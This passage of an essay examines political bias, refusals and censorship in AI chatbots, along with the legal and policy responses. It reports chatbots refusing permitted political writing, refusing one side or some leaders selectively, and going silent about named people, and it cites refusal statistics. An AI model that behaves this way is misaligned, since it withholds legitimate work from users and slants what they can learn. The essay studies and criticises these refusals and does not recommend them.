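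Democrats agreed about the direction of the slant, so conservative sensitivity cannot fully explain the ratings. But the study measures how readers perceive answers, and they can perceive an accurate answer as partisan. If a chatbot says that people are warming the climate, some readers will think it sounds like a Democrat. Lukianoff would add that experts can agree and still be wrong, and public ratings cannot settle that either.

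Paired requests avoid part of this difficulty, because they compare a model with itself. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. One request might ask for an essay supporting a Democratic policy, and the other for an essay supporting the Republican alternative. A model then graded whether the two answers showed the same depth, quality and willingness to help. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

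Llama fulfilled 95% of The Future of Free Speech's requests but came last of the six models in Anthropic's comparison. Both results can be right, because a model can write essays for both sides and put much more effort into one of them. A model can also refuse requests without favouring a side, as Claude did in 2024, when its refusals were perfectly balanced. Anthropic's method also has a limitation, because two equally thin or equally misleading essays would pass.

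OpenAI (2025), in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, looked instead for five faults in individual answers: stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, inflaming the user's view, dismissing it, and refusing without good reason. The test used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from neutral to heavily partisan. The models were close to objective on neutral questions but less so on emotional ones, and heated liberal questions produced more bias than heated conservative ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than its predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT answers in real use showed any political bias, but most ChatGPT answers aren't about politics, so the figure is little guide to how ChatGPT handles an argument over abortion.

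Both companies built their own tests, chose what would count as bias and used their own models as graders. But Anthropic published its method so that others could repeat it, and it ranked two competitors above its own models, which makes the comparison easier to trust. Together with the readers' ratings, the results support a modest version of Lukianoff's claim. American chatbots have tended to lean left, but by late 2025 most of the leading ones would argue either side's case with similar care when asked.

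### Grok, Chinese models and criticism of autocrats

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, presented its chatbot Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative, and critics have accused it of leaning right. As Greene and Shapiro recount, users found signs in early 2025 that Grok had been ignoring sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump. That May it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, after somebody had changed its hidden instructions. Yet the readers in Westwood's study judged the answers of Grok 3, the model of that period, to be well to the left. Both observations can be true. Grok learned from much the same writing as its rivals, and a few lines of instructions can push it the other way on one subject without altering the rest.

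DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, the two Chinese models in the 2025 refusal test, were the only ones that declined to explain an argument. They refused only on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre, the treatment of the Uyghurs and Xi Jinping's consolidation of power. The Future of Free Speech attributes their poor ranking to the Chinese state's strict control of AI output. These are the clearest cases of chatbots refusing a whole subject, and they have little to do with the American expert class that worries Lukianoff.

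American models also refuse some requests to criticise foreign governments. The test of ten commercial models mentioned earlier comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. The Board's researchers asked the models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the king of Thailand, citing Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, even though the researchers were working from Australia, where no law forbids such a flyer.

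Some models responded that they had a general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote the flyer when the leader was Trump or King Charles III. The averages also combine very different results for individual models. According to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the flyers, while Claude, Llama and DeepSeek accounted for much of the gap.

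When the researchers asked for opinions, the models that gave one were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments, and they cited human rights when they advised against supporting the restrictive ones. They were also more likely to advise against protesting under restrictive governments, usually because protesters might be harmed. Counting only refusals would therefore make these models appear to side with censors, despite their stated preference for freer governments.

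The Oversight Board could not determine the cause. A model may be cautious because warnings about Thai law are common in its training text, or because it was tuned to stop when the user could be in danger. Governments can also influence the training text. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* describes a separate study in which American university researchers found that US-built models are vulnerable to foreign control when trained on non-English material that governments have influenced.

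### What the companies' rules require

In a 2025 account of its tests, Anthropic says it trains Claude to discuss politics in a balanced way, to avoid volunteering opinions on disputed issues, and to give answers that would not let a reader identify it as conservative or liberal. OpenAI says in an account of its own tests that ChatGPT should be objective by default, though users can still ask it to argue a side. The one-sided refusals of 2024 would violate these standards, but refusing both sides would not, so the companies also measure refusals. Meta, for example, reported that Llama 4 declined fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for an earlier version.

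The rules for users are much vaguer. The Future of Free Speech found that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all publicly committed to free expression and a diversity of viewpoints. But every company except xAI also banned hateful content and disinformation, and none of them fully explained what harm the bans were meant to prevent. Google banned "hatred or hate speech" without saying whom the ban protected. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba prohibited misinformation or disinformation without defining it. Only Mistral gave a closed list of the groups its hate-speech rule covered, but its terms of service contradicted that list by ending a similar one with "etc."

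A vague ban on hateful content can produce a political lean even if no rule requires one, because raters must decide for themselves whether, for example, a post opposing transgender women's participation in women's sport is hateful.

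## Whether a company's tuning is censorship, and who should correct it

Suppose raters mark down posts about women's sport as hateful, and a chatbot learns to refuse to write them. Whether that is censorship depends partly on who wanted the refusal. A legislature might have ordered it, an official might have hinted at an investigation until the company gave in (known as jawboning), or the company might have chosen it freely. The user gets the same refusal in each case, but American law treats the three causes very differently.

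The First Amendment forbids nearly any government order to suppress a political opinion. It also forbids officials from threatening a company into suppressing one, though they may try to persuade it. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court sided unanimously with the National Rifle Association, which had accused a New York regulator of coercing insurers into dropping it because of its gun advocacy. A company's own free choice does not violate the First Amendment, however one-sided it is.

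### Masnick's objection

In a Techdirt response to Lukianoff's story about the Jim Jordan poem, Mike Masnick wrote that a private AI service can refuse to write about anything. He argued that someone who built a chatbot to praise one party and mock the other would be exercising their right to free speech, so the government had no reason to get involved.

The part about free speech assumes that a chatbot's output counts as speech under the Constitution. Corbin Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that it does, and that otherwise the government would decide which answers chatbots may give. Barthold works for NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, but at a September panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) he put users' rights ahead of companies'. He said Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though Aristotle has no First Amendment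 rights. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, had just told the same panel that only some of what developers do is expressive and that the hard part is working out which.

Masnick is right about the law. Under Barthold's argument, officials can't block an answer that a company is willing to give, but users have no right to an answer the company doesn't want to give.

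But Lukianoff had not said that ChatGPT's refusal broke the law. When FIRE (2025) announced its grants for AI projects, he said that the First Amendment restrains governments but that "the principles of free speech must also be translated into code". He and Masnick disagree about whether a lawful choice can still deserve criticism on free-speech grounds. Masnick takes bias in AI seriously when it affects job applicants or criminal sentences, but thinks ChatGPT's refusal to write a poem has nothing to do with free speech. A guest post on his own site, *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought*, takes the other view and suggests that restrictions on chatbots may limit what people think as well as what they say.

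### What makes a refusal censorship

In *Private Censorship*, Purdue University philosopher J.P. Messina defines censorship as trying to suppress expression because it is dangerous, threatens a moral, political or religious orthodoxy, or hurts the censor's own material interests. Friedland quotes this definition in *Caveat Censor*, a critical review of the book.

This definition doesn't require a government to be involved. It also covers much more than Lukianoff complains about, since a company that stops its chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent is suppressing something it considers dangerous. Messina thinks private censorship is often permissible, so a chatbot's refusal can be censorship without being wrong. To judge whether censorship is wrong, he asks whether the censor has a legitimate aim, acts openly, holds a near-monopoly, punishes speech proportionately and leaves people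 feeling free to voice unpopular views.

The definition requires intent, because nobody can attempt something by accident. If Gemini did become more cautious than Google wanted, its early refusals were a malfunction. They would have become censorship once Google knew about them and decided to leave them in place. Google's intent matters when deciding how harshly to judge the company, but it hardly affects what the user was able to learn.

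Market power matters because it affects people's alternatives. In FIRE's podcast *'Private Censorship' with J.P. Messina*, Messina says that people are rightly uneasy about a phone company cutting off a neo-Nazi, who also needs the phone to talk to his grandmother. Customers don't much care which phone company they use, as long as they have one. He argues that social media platforms, by contrast, compete partly by offering different rules about speech, so forcing one set of rules on all of them would take away a real choice.

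A chatbot on its own website is more like a social media platform. In the 2025 tests by The Future of Free Speech, Grok wrote every post that Claude refused, so a user whom Claude turned away could use Grok instead. A chatbot that an employer has built into everyone's email is closer to the phone company. With either kind, hidden restrictions are worse than open ones because users don't know to look elsewhere. An open refusal from one of several competing chatbots does little harm to inquiry, even if it fits Messina's definition, but a hidden omission that most of the leading chatbots share could do a lot, even if no company intended it.

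Messina worries more about laziness. He told FIRE that he had dealt with about eighteen cases of AI plagiarism and found the plagiarized work boring and homogeneous. On his reading of John Stuart Mill, conformity is a problem when people enforce it through social punishment, but voluntary agreement can be a sign of progress. Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of nineteenth-century America, disliked the loss of variety whatever caused it, and Messina thinks chatbots prove Tocqueville right. This complicates Lukianoff's case, which relies on Mill. A company may have done nothing wrong if its users stop thinking, although Mill also warned against beliefs that nobody re-examines.

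### When a company should refuse

Friedland complains that Messina pays little attention to arguments for a duty to censor. That duty is easy to defend for some requests. In *The Future of Censorship Is AI-Generated*, their TIME article warning about conformity, Mchangama and White accept that chatbots should not provide blueprints for chemical or biological weapons, or help anyone make child pornography or fake sexual images of real people. Such rules keep very little knowledge from the public and favour no political side.

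Protecting children is harder, because the danger often comes from the conversation as a whole and the company may not know the user's age. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her fourteen-year-old son, who had talked for months with one of its chatbots, killed himself. FIRE filed a brief in the case arguing that the First Amendment protects AI output, as it also does in *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*. A court can treat chatbot output as speech and still ask whether a company was careless with a child. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues that American courts should hold the companies accountable for real-world harms. If courts do, companies will have good reason to stop a role-play with a distressed teenager, but also a reason to stop adults from discussing suicide at all.

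Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google for defamation over false statements that he says its AI tools made about him. To prove "actual malice", a plaintiff must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes Starbuck's attempt to show this as a "sensational" theory, in which a chatbot allegedly produced incriminating statements about its own maker.

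The surest way to avoid such a suit is to say nothing about the person. After ChatGPT made false claims about the law professor Jonathan Turley, it stopped saying anything about him. The Highland County Press' *Who's Afraid of Jonathan Turley?* points out that a student who asks about Donald Trump's impeachment will therefore miss Turley's part in it. A chatbot that repeated only what it could trace to a published source would protect Turley better than one that invents claims, and still help the student.

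Lukianoff has not drawn a clear line between these cases and the refusals he opposes. His Reason essay with McCord and Koralus puts "safety-minded" decisions on its spectrum of censorship and gives no example of a justified one. In a statement for the Cosmos Institute, he said that AI should not create "digital hall monitors", a phrase that describes a tone to avoid but doesn't specify what a company should refuse. He could borrow the First Amendment's exceptions, such as defamation, but judges developed those to limit governments, and much dangerous technical information is legal to publish. Elon Musk has similarly equated free speech on his platform with whatever the law allows, and Messina objects that the law is confusing and sometimes wrong.

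Aaron Terr, FIRE's director of public advocacy, comes closer to a usable rule in the same podcast. He wants platforms to write narrow, well-defined rules, let users appeal and, ideally, avoid discriminating between political viewpoints. Terr was discussing social media, but his standard also applies to many chatbot refusals. It would allow a ban on recipes for nerve agents but not an undefined ban on "hateful content." It doesn't settle the Reason essay's asthma example, where the chatbot leaves something out without breaking any rule.

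### When officials demand neutrality

Terr also argues that companies that police speech invite governments to join in. In 2017 the internet company Cloudflare stopped serving The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website, and its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that Cloudflare would now find it a little harder to resist governments that wanted other sites removed. AI companies cannot avoid the problem by leaving their models untuned, because such models make poor assistants, so they are always making choices that an official can call biased.

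In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, sent demand letters to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Somebody had asked their chatbots to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". According to Bailey's office, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini put Trump last. It did not accuse Microsoft's Copilot of doing so. Bailey suggested that the companies had deceived consumers by advertising neutral answers, and he asked for all documents about suppressing or down-ranking any input to produce a "deliberately curated response". Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* notes that this request could cover nearly everything written about training a language model.

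Brown (2025) replies in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump* that private companies owe politicians no neutrality and that unhappy users can leave or organise a boycott. She also points out that Bailey was trying to suppress speech the chatbots had produced, while the chatbots had not suppressed anything Trump said.

Messina makes a respectable argument similar to Bailey's consumer-protection theory, saying that platforms which promise free speech and then restrict it can come close to fraud. But that charge makes sense only when a company has promised something that others can check. For example, a company has lied if it denies having a filter that it does have. An attorney general who dislikes how a chatbot ranks presidents is merely disagreeing with an opinion, even if the company promised neutrality.

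Two law professors told Platformer that the companies would have a strong case in court. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said that Bailey could not use the threat of a consumer-protection case to change how chatbots rank Trump. Evelyn Douek of Stanford added that the legal rule doesn't help much if companies would rather appease officials than fight them. The letters could also expose embarrassing internal emails, however a court might rule. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or didn't respond.

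Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had a stronger complaint. Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, had generated defamatory stories about her and a conservative activist. When a Google executive told a Senate hearing that language models sometimes make things up, she answered, "Well, then you need to shut it down." Mchangama reports in *How to fight back against government censorship of chatbots* that Google disabled consumer access to Gemma the next day. Blackburn had a real grievance and could have sued, but she demanded the removal of a whole model for a fault that every language model has. Her demands also went beyond false statements about individuals. Compact's *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* quotes her later outline for AI regulation, which would protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities", but a law that protected conservatives by name would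 itself discriminate by viewpoint.

The largest step was the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that Trump signed on 23 July. It warns that ideological biases built into AI models can make their output less accurate. Lukianoff had told Congress much the same, and the order's examples include Gemini's images of popes and Vikings. Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025) reports that the order bars federal agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias.

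The order falls somewhere between a command and jawboning. A government can choose what it buys, and R Street Institute's *Trump’s Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem* notes that the order doesn't directly regulate how companies build models. But a company that sells the same model to everyone may retune it for everyone to keep a federal contract. Critics quoted in MarketBeat's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* said the administration was using contracts to pressure companies into censoring themselves, and compared this to China's approach. R Street adds that the order leaves "top-down" and "bias" undefined, so a later president could apply the same words to different opinions.

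The pressure has since grown. *Trump's FTC Is Threatening to Punish Big Tech for "Woke AI"* (Ludwig, 2026) describes moves by the Federal Trade Commission, whose powers extend to companies without government contracts. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials guidance on carrying out Trump's demands for "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

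FIRE condemned Bailey's letter even though his complaint resembled Lukianoff's own. It accused him of misusing consumer-protection law to censor, and noted that he had represented Missouri when it sued the Biden administration for pressing social networks to remove posts about COVID-19. On the executive order, R Street quotes Lukianoff saying that having the government decide what such principles mean in practice "is where things always get hairy". That is milder than the "most chilling threat" he saw in regulation in 2024, but one sentence quoted in someone else's article is weak evidence of his view. The criticism of Blackburn is Mchangama's, not FIRE's.

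On the whole, FIRE has been even-handed. Lukianoff and Goldstein attacked state laws on algorithmic discrimination, a cause championed mostly by Democrats. FIRE has also challenged the Trump administration over a Facebook group and an app that report on immigration agents, and FIRE's *Federal officials agree to end censorship of Facebook group and app* reports that the government agreed to permanently stop suppressing them. Still, Lukianoff first raised chatbot bias at a hearing chaired by Jim Jordan, who in March 2025 subpoenaed 16 technology companies about whether the Biden administration had pushed them to censor AI. Lukianoff can't control how politicians use his warnings about chatbot bias.

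### Remedies without a regulator

Lukianoff and his co-authors want competition to correct most of the bias. In the Reason essay, they ask for users to be able to compare models side by side and take their data with them when they switch. In *Should we fear the woke AI?*, Douthat reports the relaxed view that people would abandon a search engine that behaved like Gemini. Public ridicule did get Google to withdraw the Viking pictures within days. But those pictures were obviously wrong, and omissions are seldom so easy to spot.

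New competitors also need money. The essay acknowledges that the cost of computing puts replicating a leading model "out of reach for almost everyone". OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that training GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million. Competition among a handful of rich companies may expose one company's peculiar refusals, but is much less likely to expose a bias that all their models learned from the same writing.

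Open-weight models make a company's tuning cheaper to correct, because changing a model costs far less than building one. The search company Perplexity retrained a DeepSeek model to answer questions that the Chinese government censors. Open weights also limit jawboning. Google could close its own public access to Gemma, but it could not delete the copies that people had already downloaded. Anyone can also remove the refusals that protect against weapons and child abuse, a risk the Reason essay doesn't discuss. The essay does concede that open weights reveal only part of how a company made a model. Meta still withheld much of that information when it released Llama 3.

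Transparency can apply to the government or to companies. FIRE's proposed SMART Act would require federal officials to disclose what they tell online services, including chatbots, about moderating content. That would expose jawboning but wouldn't affect a company's own tuning. A company could make its tuning more transparent by publishing its chatbot's hidden instructions and having the chatbot say when a rule has stopped it from answering. But a law requiring this would give officials a new way to pressure companies. Bailey's letter, for example, took the form of a demand for transparency.

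Ranking AI models publicly would not require a law. In *When it Comes to AI, the Market for Truth Outperforms the Ministry*, Mattox and Krosse, who work for the philanthropic group Stand Together and not for FIRE, propose ranking models the way FIRE ranks colleges on free speech. The top score in FIRE's ranking rose from 64% in 2020 to nearly 80% in 2026, but that doesn't show that most colleges improved. A company can also learn to game a ranking. Mistral lost points in The Future of Free Speech's ranking for making no public commitment to free speech, which it could fix by issuing a press release. Rankings will work better if most of the score depends on how a model responds to requests its maker has not seen.

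FIRE and the Cosmos Institute have put $1 million in cash and computing credits into their own remedy, grants for truth-seeking AI projects. Most awards are between $1,000 and $10,000, and winners get 90 days to build a working prototype. The suggested projects include an AI that challenges its user's assumptions, an arena where models debate before a live crowd, and a tamper-proof public log of every answer a model gives. The Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists 27 builders chosen from hundreds of applications, and its *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* adds 24 more. If all 51 had received $10,000, their awards would total about half the fund.

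These sums are too small to build a rival to ChatGPT, and that isn't the programme's aim. It pays for tools that mostly have to run on somebody else's model and will inherit its blind spots. For example, the log would show that a company had quietly changed an answer, but not that the answer had left something out from the start. Selecting 51 builders is also no evidence that their tools work. Testing that would mean giving people a false claim to examine, letting half of them use one of the tools, and comparing how many errors each half caught.

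Lukianoff's Reality Test Project targets the scholarship that chatbots learn from. As Gibb describes it, the project would use AI and replication studies to find out which published claims fail. Kling doubts that anyone needs AI to see how badly universities are behaving. Gibb objects to government funding of universities on First Amendment grounds. The amendment bars Congress from establishing a religion, and he thinks federal funding establishes a set of approved beliefs in much the same way. In his view, checking the research afterwards would treat the symptoms, and the project itself would be "just another institution waiting to be captured".

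Subsidies influence what scholars study, and therefore the text chatbots are trained on. But private sponsors have interests too, as drug companies do when they pay for trials of their own products. Ending federal grants would also remove much of the money for replication and for the research that needs replicating. Gibb's warning about capture is harder to answer. Whoever runs the Reality Test Project will choose which claims to test, and could discredit one side's research by testing only that side's claims. Choosing claims by lottery from a published list, and reporting those that hold up as prominently as those that fail, would make that much harder.
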